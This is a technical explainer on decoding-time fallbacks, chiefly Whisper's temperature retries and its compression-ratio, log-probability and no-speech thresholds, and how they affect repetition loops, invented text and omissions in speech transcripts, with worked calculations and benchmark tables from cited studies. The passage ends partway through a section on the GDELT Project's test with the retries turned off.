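# Decoding-time fallbacks and their effects on faithfulness

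## How models generate text and how generation fails

Speech recognisers, machine translators and chatbots generate text in much the same way. A neural network produces one small piece of text, adds it to its input, and produces the next. Sometimes this process visibly fails, most often when the system repeats a phrase until it reaches its length limit. Engineers have written rules, called decoding-time fallbacks, that deal with such output during generation without changing the model. Some discard a bad attempt and try again with more randomness. Others lower the scores of words that have already appeared, or compare several candidate texts before choosing one.

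The best-documented case is Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. It retries a passage when its first attempt looks wrong. Whisper is still widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports roughly 4.6 million downloads a month for Whisper's large-v3 version.

### From scores to words

The pieces are tokens, meaning words or fragments of words. At each step the model takes in the source, if there is one, together with the text so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax formula turns those scores into probabilities. For a token *i* with score *u*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write it in essentially this form:

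$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

*T* is the temperature. Suppose a recogniser has output "Bring a warm" and only three next tokens are possible: "coat" with a score of 3, "boat" with 2 and "goat" with 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 2 they are about 51%, 31% and 19%, and at 0.5 about 87%, 12% and 2%. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, but it never changes how the tokens rank by probability.

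Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into an actual text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "coat". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and at a temperature of 1 it writes "boat" about one time in four. (Nucleus sampling, a common variant, discards the improbable tail before drawing.)

Beam search keeps the *k* most probable partial texts at each step, where a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose that after "Bring" the model gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "your" 0.4. The most probable next token is "warm" (0.5) after "a" and "coat" (0.9) after "your". Greedy decoding picks "a" and then "warm", a pair with a probability of 0.30. Beam search with *k* = 2 keeps both "a" and "your" and finds "your coat", which has a probability of 0.36. If the speaker said "a warm coat",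 beam search has produced a less accurate text than greedy decoding, even though the model rates it as more probable.

### Loops, inventions and omissions

Imagine a short recording from a harbour. A woman says, "The ferry leaves at nine. Bring a warm coat," and several seconds of engine noise follow. A transcript of it can go wrong in three ways that matter here:

- A loop repeats a word or phrase many times without support in the source: "The ferry leaves at nine. The ferry leaves at nine. The ferry leaves at nine," and so on to the length limit.
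- An invention is fluent output with no basis in the source: "The ferry leaves at nine. Bring a warm coat. Children travel free." Research papers usually call this a hallucination.
- An omission leaves out something the source contains: "The ferry leaves at nine."

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) gives similar examples from real Whisper large-v3 transcripts of Indian-accented English. A sentence about an unpopular officer came out as "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of". Another speaker's advice to "just grow sea monkeys" became "just go and see what happens". A reader can spot the first error without hearing the recording, but the second reads like ordinary speech.

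People repeat themselves, so repeated text in a transcript is not always a decoding loop. *CAST* (2026) describes a television captioning system whose detector ignores any phrase that recurs fewer than six times in a row, so that a spoken "no no no" is kept in full. With that threshold, the detector flagged 55 of 9,001 segments, or 0.61%. Whisper can also omit real repetitions. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) reports a small test of two recognisers on a recorded utterance joined to itself a known number of times. Whisper large-v3 transcribed a quarter of the repeats, while a recogniser without a language-model decoder transcribed all of them. The decoder's learned bias toward typical text caused Whisper's omissions.

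All three definitions refer to a source and imply a standard of faithfulness, which is agreement between the output and the audio, document or sentence it is meant to render. Factuality is agreement with the facts about the world. If a speaker says the ferry leaves at nine but it leaves at ten, a word-for-word transcript is faithful but false, and a recogniser that changed the hour to ten would have invented something the speaker didn't say. When a chatbot answers a question from memory, there is no source to render, so factuality is the only standard that applies, and an invention is a false statement of fact.

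### Why loops start and persist

Loops persist because each repetition makes another more likely. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model, repeated copies of a phrase and measured the probability of another copy. That probability rose with each repetition for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including phrases sampled at random. Newer models behave similarly. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tracked a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, one that writes out long chains of working before it answers, and found that its uncertainty about the next token dropped abruptly towards zero when a loop began.

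That makes it difficult to escape a loop late, as the softmax formula shows. If the model is choosing between two tokens and the one that continues the loop has a probability of 99%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers that probability only to about 91%.

A model can learn to loop even if very few of its training examples do. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to find paths through a graph and made one training example in a thousand an endless loop. The networks started out normally, but once a trace had begun to loop, the probability of looping again rose towards 1.

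Repetition loops probably have more than one mechanism. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) produced the same loops in two ways. They fed the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences to Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, and decoded greedily; 82% ended in repetition. They then took each repeated sequence and presented it to the model twice, as a pattern to copy. The output was identical in both conditions, but the internal activity differed. After natural text, the model gave the looping tokens high probability from the first cycle, and many attention heads (the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one) each contributed a little to the repetition. In the copying condition, the probability started low and rose sharply at about the second cycle, a few heads contributed most of the effect, and some others counteracted it. Two heads were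 active in both conditions, but later in the natural one, which suggests that a loop that starts from natural text can begin to use the copying mechanism once it has produced enough copies. The evidence comes from small models, but it is a reason to doubt that one remedy will work for every loop.

Pipis and colleagues offer the clearest account of how a loop starts. Suppose that at some point in the training text the next step moves forward with probability 0.7 and returns to an earlier step with probability 0.3, and that the model cannot distinguish the correct forward step from four others. Training loss is then lowest when the model splits the 0.7 evenly, giving each forward step 0.14. The step back is a single option, so it keeps its full 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore goes back, reaches the same fork, and goes back again. On a graph task with these probabilities, a trained network using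 greedy decoding reached the goal 5.5% of the time, whereas guessing among the five paths would succeed 20% of the time.

Models in actual use show the pattern this account predicts. On problems from a school mathematics contest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its greedy answers, while the larger model whose outputs it was trained on looped in 4%. The small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

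Missing knowledge can also cause a model to repeat itself. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked the smallest of Google's Gemma 4 models to list the 88 constellations. In one answer, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the remaining 41 were all "Volans". That prompt produced a loop in seven of eight attempts.

Gaps in a model's knowledge can also lead to false statements. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) prompted models for 25 facts on topics where far fewer exist. The lists typically began with correct answers, moved on to false ones and ended in repeats. Larger models gave more false answers and fewer repeats than smaller ones, so in these tests repetition and invention seem to be alternative outcomes of the same lack of knowledge. The experiments measured factuality, and the paper leaves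 faithfulness to a given text for later work.

A speech recogniser can lack the information it needs because the audio is unclear or contains no speech. Whisper has an encoder, which turns sound into numerical representations, and a decoder, which writes text from them. Zolkepli describes the decoder as a language model conditioned on the encoder, and argues that it relies mainly on patterns learned from text when the acoustic evidence is weak or absent. The explanation by Pipis and colleagues plausibly applies here too, although their experiments involved no audio. Many words fit a muffled sound slightly, so each gets a small share of the probability, while repeating the phrase just written remains an easy continuation. In Zolkepli's tests, which used greedy decoding and no fallback, Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips that contained only room tone.

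An experiment on Whisper also suggests a link between loops and the audio. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) collected 102 recordings that tended to send large-v3 into loops. They then replaced the activity of single components with activity recorded while the model processed a different, clean clip. Replacing cross-attention, the part of the decoder that reads from the encoder, in one layer stopped 76% of the loops, and a second layer accounted for another 13%. Replacing self-attention, which reads the decoder's own earlier text, had no measurable effect. This is a little surprising, given how much of the discussion so far concerns models copying their own text. It suggests that loops in Whisper depend on how the decoder reads the audio as well as on the text it has already written. Because the replacement activity came from another recording, it could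 break a loop without adding any information about the clip being transcribed.

### The masked-speech benchmark

If weak evidence triggers loops, deleting part of the signal should produce many of them. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine speech recognisers on audio with parts removed. In the harshest version, they silenced several separate chunks totalling 30% of each recording, across roughly 26,000 recordings of American speakers reading prompts. Every system decoded greedily, without sampling or beam search. They counted insertions, the output words that match nothing in the reference transcript, and sorted them into loops, function words and other content. They also report word error rate, which is the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words in the reference.

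| System | What writes the text | Insertions | Share that are loops | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | No language model | – | under 2% | 58.9% |
| Whisper-small | Decoder trained on transcripts | 51,797 | 86% | 57.8% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Decoder trained on transcripts | 10,365 | 35% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Pretrained language model | 1,353 | 3% | 33.9% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | Pretrained language model | 4,552 | 30% | 35.8% |
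| Granite-Speech 2B and 8B | Pretrained language model | 7,689 and 10,187 | 49–57% | 43.4% and 38.4% |

Whisper-small's loops total about 44,500 words. The 86% is a share of inserted words, not of clips. One loop can add hundreds of words, so the loops may come from relatively few recordings.

Wav2Vec2 almost never looped, because it estimates characters for each slice of audio and never feeds its own output back in, so it has no earlier text to copy. But avoiding loops did not help it recover the silenced speech. Its transcripts were about as inaccurate as Whisper-small's, and more than half of its insertions were phonetic garble.

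A decoder that takes its own output as input therefore seems to be necessary for large-scale looping, but it is not sufficient, since Qwen3-ASR has a full language model for a decoder and hardly looped at all. Ginjala and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each system compresses the audio before it reaches the decoder. Qwen3-ASR compresses it little, Granite-Speech compresses it heavily, and Canary-Qwen falls between them in both compression and looping. This explanation fits the rest of the evidence, since a decoder that receives less of the audio has less information to keep its output faithful to the source. It is not proven, however, because the systems also differ in their training data, and Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of training data from those of compression.

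### What a fallback leaves unchanged

If a detector catches the loop in the ferry recording, the system can retry at a higher temperature, penalise the repeated phrase or widen the beam. These fallbacks change how tokens are chosen but add no evidence about what the woman said. If "Bring a warm coat" had a fair share of the probability and greedy decoding missed it, a different rule may well recover it. If not, the system has to pick from whatever else is likely under the model, which could be a sentence about children's fares or an early end to the transcript.

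Lazaridis and colleagues found a version of this problem when they suppressed loops in Gemma 4 by editing the models' weights. When they allowed the two larger models longer answers, many failures turned into endless self-correction over the same uncertain fact. They write that suppressing repetition "cannot supply a missing fact". Evaluating any fallback therefore requires checking what replaces the loop and how often the replacement agrees with the source.

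## Compression ratio and other automatic signs of failed output

A speech recogniser in everyday use has no correct transcript to compare its output with, so a fallback needs a sign of failure that software can compute from the output or from the model's own probabilities. Whisper processes a recording in 30-second windows and computes three such signs for each window. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Whisper, gives the default thresholds.

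| Signal | What it measures | Alarm | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | Size of the text divided by its size after compression | Above 2.4 | Loops |
| Average log-probability | The model's confidence per token | Below −1 | Guesswork |
| No-speech probability | How likely the model considers silence | Above 0.6, if the average log-probability is also below −1 | Text written over silence or noise |

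If either of the first two signs appears, Whisper decodes the window again at a higher temperature. If both conditions in the last row hold, it skips the window.

### Confidence and silence

The average log-probability is

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_t$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote and *n* is the number of tokens, including the marker that ends the text. An average of −1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% per token. In an example from OpenAI's documentation for developers, OpenAI's *Create transcription*, an ordinary sentence about a beach has an average of −0.29, or about 75% per token.

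Average log probability is a poor way to detect loops, because a model becomes almost certain of its next token once it starts repeating itself. Suppose Whisper writes ten tokens with a probability of 30% each. Their average log probability is −1.2, which is low enough to fail the test. If Whisper then repeats them for another 190 tokens at 99% each, the average rises to −0.07. Whisper needs a separate test for repetition because the loop makes the transcript look more reliable.

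An invented sentence can go undetected in the same way when its score is averaged with that of real speech. In the ferry recording, suppose the model gives each of the twelve tokens of real speech a probability of 90% and each of the four tokens in "Children travel free." a probability of 20%. The invented sentence would score −1.6 by itself, but the whole transcript scores −0.48 and passes.

Some of Whisper's training audio contained no speech, and the model learned to output a special marker for it. The no-speech probability is the probability of that marker at the first step of transcription, before the model has written any words. OpenAI's *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments* explains that retrying can't change this probability because it doesn't depend on sampling.

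Radford and colleagues found that the probability of the no-speech marker alone did not identify silence well enough, and that combining it with the average log-probability worked better. Whisper keeps text with a high enough average log-probability even when the no-speech marker also has a high probability. This protects quiet or noisy speech, but it also means that Whisper keeps words it invents over engine noise if their average log-probability is high enough.

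One of Whisper's developers wrote that he chose 0.6 because it worked acceptably on a few datasets, and that other audio might need other values. Changing it doesn't seem to help much, though. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports results for five thresholds on three collections of non-speech sound. At the default, Whisper hallucinated on an average of 47% of clips. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduced this only to 46%, but raising it to 0.9 increased it to 72%, so the check does remove some hallucinations. Its success varies widely with the kind of sound. At the default, the rate was 21% on one collection and 76% on another.

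The tests can also interfere with one another. A loop over background noise may have a high no-speech probability, a high compression ratio and a good average log-probability. An earlier version of OpenAI's code treated such a window as silent and did not retry it. A later step then applied the two-part rule, which did not classify the window as silent, so the loop could stay in the transcript. OpenAI's *Bugfix* corrected the inconsistency by counting a window as silent only if it has failed the log-probability test.

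### How the compression ratio works

Compression programs shorten text by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier copies. Whisper uses a standard one called zlib, which stores its data in the DEFLATE format. The Network Working Group's specification for DEFLATE describes two kinds of element: literal bytes, for text that has not appeared before, and pointers, for text that has. Each pointer gives the number of bytes to copy (the length) and how far back to find them (the distance).

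Zolkepli found that Whisper repeated certain phrases over and over on audio that didn't contain them, and one was "thank you for watching". A single copy of the phrase has 22 one-byte characters. DEFLATE's simplest code uses 8 bits for each English letter or space and another 10 to mark the start and end of the data. The total is 186 bits, which rounds up to 24 bytes. zlib adds a header and a checksum totalling 6 bytes, which brings the compressed size to 30 bytes. The compression ratio is therefore 22/30, or about 0.7, which means that compression made the phrase longer.

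Three copies with spaces between them take 68 bytes. The compressed version contains the first copy, one space and a single pointer, which is an instruction to go back 23 bytes and copy 45. The space and the pointer add only about 3 bytes, so the compressed total is 33 bytes and the ratio is 2.1. Each further copy adds 23 bytes to the text but only changes the length in the pointer.

| Copies | Text (bytes) | Compressed (bytes) | Ratio | Above 2.4? |
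|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 30 | 0.7 | No |
| 3 | 68 | 33 | 2.1 | No |
| 4 | 91 | 33 | 2.8 | Yes |
| 10 | 229 | 33 | 6.9 | Yes |

(zlib can use a byte more than this hand calculation, which lowers the ratios slightly but leaves each on the same side of the threshold.)

The compression ratio threshold catches "thank you for watching" when the phrase is repeated four times. It misses the phrase when it appears once, whether or not anyone said it, because the ratio measures only repetition. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, since a single invented sentence has about the same ratio as a single real one.

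Short loops can pass the compression check too. *J-j-j-just Stutter* (Sridhar and Wu, 2025) lists a clip in which a speaker stuttered on the word "a" and Whisper large-v2 wrote "Woof, woof, woof, woof, woof." By the same calculation, that text compresses from 29 bytes to 18, a ratio of 1.6.

### Text length and language

The number of repetitions needed to exceed the compression threshold also depends on the other text in the window. Suppose 400 characters of ordinary speech compress to 250 bytes, a ratio of 1.6, and the model then starts repeating the last 22 characters. The copies add almost nothing to the compressed size, so the ratio passes 2.4 at about 600 characters, after roughly nine extra copies. A window containing only the loop fails at the fourth copy.

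A single threshold also has different effects on different writing systems. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a Hindi, Thai or Chinese character usually three. Whisper's original code, as quoted in Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition*, divided the number of characters by the number of compressed bytes. The current code divides the number of uncompressed bytes by the number of compressed bytes. The two formulas give the same ratio for plain English but can give very different ratios for other languages.

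Another recurring invented phrase in Zolkepli's collection is *Продолжение следует*, Russian for "to be continued". By a rough calculation, four copies of it have a compression ratio of about 1.6 under the original formula and about 3 under the current one. The threshold was 2.4 in both cases, so the same loop would have passed the original test but fails the current one.

The current formula probably errs in the other direction, scoring some non-Latin scripts too high. Nearly every Cyrillic letter begins with one of two bytes, and in Hindi and Thai the first two bytes of each character hardly vary. Ordinary text in these scripts therefore repeats bytes whatever its wording, and it should score closer to 2.4 than English does. It is unclear how many correct transcripts fail the test as a result. At least one user has reported that Whisper's three thresholds made large-v2 drop correct passages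 in Chinese and Japanese, but that user blamed them together.

The compression threshold also depends on the software. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use to run Whisper, compresses the token numbers instead of the text. The example settings in *whisper large v3 turbo*, the page for a faster version of the model, therefore use a threshold of 1.35. According to Zolkepli, vLLM, a common system for running models in production, exposes none of the three thresholds.

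### A test on human-annotated calls

Most of these examples are constructed. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) measured how well various signals detect hallucinations in transcripts of real company earnings calls. Human annotators had marked the hallucinations in the output of several recognisers. Of 3,611 outputs from Whisper large-v3, they marked 858 (23.8%) as hallucinations and 18 (0.5%) as hallucinations with looping.

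The GDELT Project's *Experiments With Whisper ASR* quotes Whisper's creators describing the repeat loop as the most common failure. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the creators were explaining why Whisper retries, and retries may have removed some loops before the annotators saw the text. Even so, loops were a tiny part of the problem in the finished transcripts of these calls.

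Two measures of accuracy are needed to follow the results. The first, F1, combines precision, the share of flagged outputs that really are hallucinations, with recall, the share of hallucinations that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a detector flags 100 outputs, and 60 of them are among the 120 hallucinations in the data, its precision is 60%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is about 55%. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen good output. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

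Jasiński and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Whisper's three signals, and it reached an F1 of 23.6%. Flagging every output would score about 38%, given the overall rate of hallucination in the dataset. Part of the shortfall may come from the classifier's cut-off, since a simple classifier often flags too few outputs when most of its training examples are good. The signals may still carry some information about hallucinations, but this result gives little reason to rely on them for detection.

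Counting repeated five-word sequences, a measure that *WhisperX* (2023) used to compare recognisers, was no better, with an AUC of 50.3%. This is about what one would expect with only 18 loops in the data, because the count could find every loop and still be useless for the other 858 outputs. The best single measure that needed no correct transcript was the number of characters per second of audio, with an AUC of 68.2%.

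The study also tested more elaborate detectors:

| Detector | Needs a correct transcript? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's three signals | No | 23.6% |
| Large language model | No | 32.8% |
| Several text measures combined | No | 37.7% |
| Large language model | Yes | 58.7% |
| Probe of Whisper's decoder | No | 65.5% (62.1% on the test set) |
| Several text measures combined | Yes | 62.8% |
| Text measures and probe combined | Yes | 68.3% |

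The probe is a small neural network that takes as input the decoder's internal activity over the whole transcript. It scored 65.5% in cross-validation, in which the researchers repeatedly trained it on part of the data and tested it on the rest, and 62.1% on the separate test set. Both scores are far higher than those of the other detectors that work without a correct transcript. Whisper's internal activity evidently contains information about invented text that its three standard signals miss.

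Where that evidence sits in the network may help explain the difference. Simpler probes of single layers worked best in the middle of the decoder, with an AUC of about 82% around layer 15 of 32, and did significantly worse in the last few layers. The average log-probability comes from the output of the last layer, where the evidence is harder to read. However, the probe needs access to the model's internals, has been tried only on Whisper and, at 62.1%, still makes many mistakes. About 12% of hallucinations were missed by the probe, the text measures and the language model alike, and almost all of these were single short words such as "was" or "The".

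Zolkepli searched other recordings from the same collection of calls for clips in which large-v3 repeated a token at least six times in a row or wrote words where a separate speech detector found no speech. About 0.4% of clips met either condition. The annotators worked on different clips and counted even single invented words, so this figure isn't directly comparable with their 23.8%. But the gap is so large that loops and text over silence probably account for only a small part of what Whisper invents on these calls.

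### Real repetition

The compression ratio depends only on the text. A correct transcript of a chorus sung four times gets the same score as one line of it repeated in a loop, and a correct transcript of a speaker saying "no" twelve times in a row gets about 2.9. Both correct transcripts would be flagged as failed output if each were the only text in its window.

Researchers who look for loops usually set their cut-offs high enough to allow ordinary repetition. Zolkepli and the captioning system in *CAST* both require at least six repeats in a row. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) sets its cut-off above five repeats of a five-word sequence, the most that deliberate repetition in requests to voice assistants produced in a preliminary check of 100 utterances. These rules count different things, but all of them tolerate more repetition than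 Whisper's threshold of 2.4 does when the output is only a repeated phrase like "thank you for watching". None of these studies measures how often Whisper's threshold raises a false alarm.

Songs are difficult to check for repetition because no fixed number of repeats separates a chorus from a decoding loop. *Exploiting Music Source Separation for Automatic Lyrics Transcription with Whisper* (2025) instead compares the output with the correct lyrics and looks for blocks of inserted words. Manual inspection found few false positives, although the method misses short runs of invented words. Because it requires the correct lyrics, it is useful for research but rarely for ordinary transcription.

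Stuttered speech contains real repetition that some speakers want to keep in their transcripts. Sridhar and Wu, who both stutter, tested Whisper on 2,621 three-second podcast clips. They compared the output with two sets of transcripts, one that kept all the repetitions and one that left them out. Whisper large-v3 was more accurate than large-v2 on every type of stutter and both kinds of transcript, except that it was worse at transcribing repeated words verbatim. When one speaker said "which is which is terrible which is", large-v3 wrote "which is terrible which is terrible".

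The compression test probably didn't cause that error. A correct transcript of the clip would score only about 1.2, because three seconds of speech rarely contain enough repeated text to reach 2.4. It seems more likely that large-v3 itself tends to tidy up the speech it transcribes. However, the researchers ran the two versions through different software, which could explain some of the difference.

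Stuttering can also set off the repetition that the test is meant to catch. Large-v2 hallucinated on 22.6% of clips in which speakers repeated a sound, and large-v3 on 6.9%, compared with 3.3% and 0.9% of fluent clips. When one speaker said "all to", large-v3 produced more than a hundred copies of "oh". The compression ratio of that text would be far above 2.4, so either the check was off or the retries failed as well.

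Whisper handles real repetition worse as the number of repeats grows. In *Repetition, Not Length*, large-v3 returned no text in 60 of 108 trials on recordings made of 4 to 32 copies of the same utterance. In an initial audit, every recording with 16 or 32 copies produced an empty transcript. A threshold might have suppressed some of the text, or the model might have generated none. Either way, a check for excessive repetition alone would pass the empty output.

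Zolkepli's benchmark avoids this by using 1,440 clips in which a unit recurs a known number of times, so both extra and missing repeats count as errors. Without any fallback, large-v3 wrote no more repeats than the recording contained on at least 95% of the clips. The faster turbo version wrote more than 18 times too many on the worst 5%. A high compression ratio on such material could therefore easily be a false alarm for large-v3, but is more likely to indicate a real loop for turbo.

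## Retrying at a higher temperature

When a window fails the compression test or the log-probability test, Whisper discards the text and transcribes the same 30 seconds of audio again with more randomness. The code that OpenAI (2022) released with the model follows these steps:

1. Decode the window at temperature 0. The command-line program uses beam search with five beams for this attempt.
2. Test the text. If it passes, accept it.
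3. If it fails, decode the whole window again at 0.2. Beam search no longer applies. The command-line program draws five complete transcripts at random and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability.
4. Test again, and retry at 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for as long as the text keeps failing.
5. If every earlier attempt has failed, keep the attempt at 1.0, whatever it contains.
6. If the accepted text came from a temperature above 0.5, start the next window without any earlier text as context.

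A later version of the code, which a user quotes in the forum thread *How do you use Beam Search in Whisper correctly?*, also turns off beam search at temperatures above 0. In the worst case, the command-line program samples 25 transcripts for one window, so difficult audio can take much longer to process than clear speech.

The attempt at 1.0 can also be a loop, which stays in the transcript unless the window meets both conditions for silence. Whisper uses this last attempt even if an earlier one failed only narrowly and was closer to what the speaker said. Some developers have adapted Whisper to use the highest-confidence attempt that passes the compression test instead. One tester saw slight improvements in English, Korean and Japanese after a week.

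Step 6 limits how much a bad attempt can affect later windows. Whisper normally gives the decoder the text of earlier windows as context, and Radford and colleagues found that this improved accuracy when the text came from a temperature below 0.5. Text from attempts at 0.2 and 0.4 is therefore used as context for the next window. After an attempt at a higher temperature, the decoder gets neither that attempt's text nor any earlier text.

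### Which settings turn the retries on

The retries don't run everywhere, and a temperature setting of 0 can have opposite effects depending on how a developer runs Whisper.

| Way of running Whisper | Effect of setting the temperature to 0 |
|---|---|
| Python function | One attempt and no retries |
| Command-line program | Up to five retries, unless the user turns off the increments |
| OpenAI's online service, according to its documentation | Automatic retries |

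The Python function defaults to a list of all six temperatures, and passing a single number replaces the whole list. The user in the forum thread wanted to compare beam search with greedy decoding and set the temperature to 0 for both, which turned off the retries in both runs. Developers using Hugging Face's Transformers library have to enable the retries themselves, and the example on the page for *whisper large v3 turbo* does so by listing the same six temperatures.

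OpenAI's developer reference for the online service says that when the temperature is set to 0, the model will raise it automatically "until certain thresholds are hit". *Inconsistencies in the Temperature parameter in Transcriptions endpoint*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports different behavior. A developer sent the service a 34-second recording of a phone call in French with the temperature explicitly set to 0, and every attempt returned "Je vous en prie" over and over. When the developer left the setting out, the service returned a conversation about a telephone fault, with wording that varied from one run to the next.

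This is what would happen if the service treated an explicit 0 as the Python function does and made only one attempt. A single report can't establish that the service works this way, but it shows what a user sees with and without randomness. The developer called the second transcript correct, although it contains "sontarbent", which is not a French word. That transcript is far more useful than the loop, but its errors are harder to notice.

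The service can return the temperature it used for each segment, along with the compression ratio and the average log-probability. A user could use the temperature to find passages that were retried at a higher temperature and check them against the audio.

### What a higher temperature changes

Retrying makes most sense when greedy decoding has narrowly missed the right token. Suppose the model gives a wrong token a probability of 55% and the right one 45%. Greedy decoding always chooses the wrong token, but sampling at a temperature of 0.2 chooses the right one 27% of the time. At the same temperature, a token with a probability of 10% against another's 90% has a chance of about 1 in 59,000. This is a good reason to start with a low temperature, since the first retry will then almost always change only choices between tokens with similar probabilities.

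Later retries reach further. Take a model that has only two options at each step and favours one of them with a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1. At temperature *T*, the probability of the favoured token is

$$p_T = \frac{0.9^{1/T}}{0.9^{1/T} + 0.1^{1/T}}$$

and the chance of choosing it 20 times running is that number to the power of 20.

| Temperature | Favoured token, one step | 20 times running | At least one such run in five samples |
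|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.998% | 99.97% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 99.6% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 97.5% | 60% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 29% | 82% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 12% | 48% |

The third column gives the chance of sampling the favoured token at 20 steps in a row, whether those tokens continue a loop or are the words the speaker said. Raising the temperature lowers this chance in both cases, so it can break a loop but can also replace correct words.

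The last column matters because, in step 3, the command-line program draws five samples and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability. In this example, no sample can score higher than an unbroken run of the favoured token, so a loop that would survive in 12% of single samples at temperature 1 survives in 48% of retries. Taking the best of five also preserves correct words to the same degree, so each retry behaves as if it were sampled at a lower temperature.

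Real loops are usually harder to break than this, because each repetition makes the next more likely. If each repeated token has a probability of 99%, a single sample at temperature 1 has an 82% chance of continuing the loop for another 20 tokens. Retrying helps because Whisper decodes the window again from the start, so it can take a different path before the loop begins, when the model is less certain.

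Retrying can also introduce errors into the part of the window that was transcribed correctly the first time. If a window has 80 tokens of clear speech followed by a loop, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 98%, a single sample at temperature 1 will get one or two of those 80 tokens wrong on average. A reader who sees only the final transcript has no reason to suspect these errors.

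The tests that decide whether Whisper accepts a retry never compare the text with the audio. If Whisper transcribes engine noise as "thank you for watching" four times in a row, the text fails the compression test. But if a retry produces the phrase only once, Whisper accepts it as long as the average log-probability is high enough, and the transcript still contains a sentence that nobody spoke.

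Real repetition causes the opposite problem. If a speaker says "no" twelve times and nothing else, the correct transcript fails the compression test, so Whisper rejects it at every temperature below 1.0. Only an incorrect transcript can end the retries early, so the rule works against faithfulness in this case. This happens only when a window contains very little other speech.

Random sampling picks some less probable tokens, which lowers the average log-probability. A retry can therefore escape a loop but fail the log-probability test, so Whisper tries again at a higher temperature than was needed to end the repetition.

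Ivgi and colleagues tested the effect of randomness directly in a language model. They repeated their fact-listing experiment with Pythia-12B, an open model, and sampled five answers per prompt at a series of increasing temperatures. As the temperature rose, the model repeated itself less but produced more false facts and fewer correct ones. They suggest that random sampling sometimes skips facts that the model has learned but produces with low confidence. The audio constrains a speech recogniser's output, so the effect could be milder there.

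### OpenAI's benchmark

Radford and colleagues tested the retries on seven collections of long English recordings. They began with greedy decoding, added beam search, and then added the retries. The table gives the word error rate at each stage, as a percentage.

| Recordings | Greedy | With beam search | With beam search and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks (TED-LIUM3) | 3.95 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
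| Late-night television clips (Meanwhile) | 5.16 | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| Mixed audio files (Kincaid46) | 9.69 | 9.42 | 9.42 |
| Podcasts (Rev16) | 11.7 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Company earnings calls (Earnings-21) | 10.7 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Company earnings calls (Earnings-22) | 14.0 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Sociolinguistic interviews (CORAAL) | 22.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Average | 11.0 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

The last two columns are identical, so the retries did not change the error rate, although Radford and colleagues write that each addition reduced it overall.

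Identical figures could still hide some changes. The TED talks come to about 2.8 hours, or roughly 26,000 words, and their figure has two decimal places, so a net change of three words would have altered it. Earnings-22 has 119 hours and roughly a million words, and its figure has only one decimal place, so several hundred words could have changed without altering it. Improvements and new errors could also have cancelled out, though this is very unlikely to have happened on all seven collections at once.

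The most likely explanation is that very few windows failed the tests once beam search was on. Radford and colleagues note that loops are more common with greedy decoding, so beam search may have prevented most of the failures that would have triggered retries. A copying mistake in the table is also possible.

On either reading, the table is weak evidence about what retries do when they run. If almost none ran, it can't show whether they restore the speaker's words or invent new ones. It also never combines retries with greedy decoding, which is how many people run Whisper. The retries are added before the step that passes text from one window to the next. Because that step can spread a loop across windows, retries might have mattered more in the complete system. Removing the retries from that system would have been a better test.

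OpenAI presented the retries as a partial solution. In the model card released with the code, it wrote that beam search and temperature scheduling reduce repetitive text "to some degree" but "not perfectly". Radford and colleagues call the whole set of decoding rules a workaround.

### A broadcast without retries

The GDELT Project found a much larger effect when it turned the retries off. In its earlier experiments, Whisper's output had varied substantially from run to run, with missing passages, repetition and hallucination. Whisper's creators had recommended disabling the temperature increments to stabilize the results. The GDELT Project tried this on a broadcast, running transcription and translation twice each with four sizes of model.

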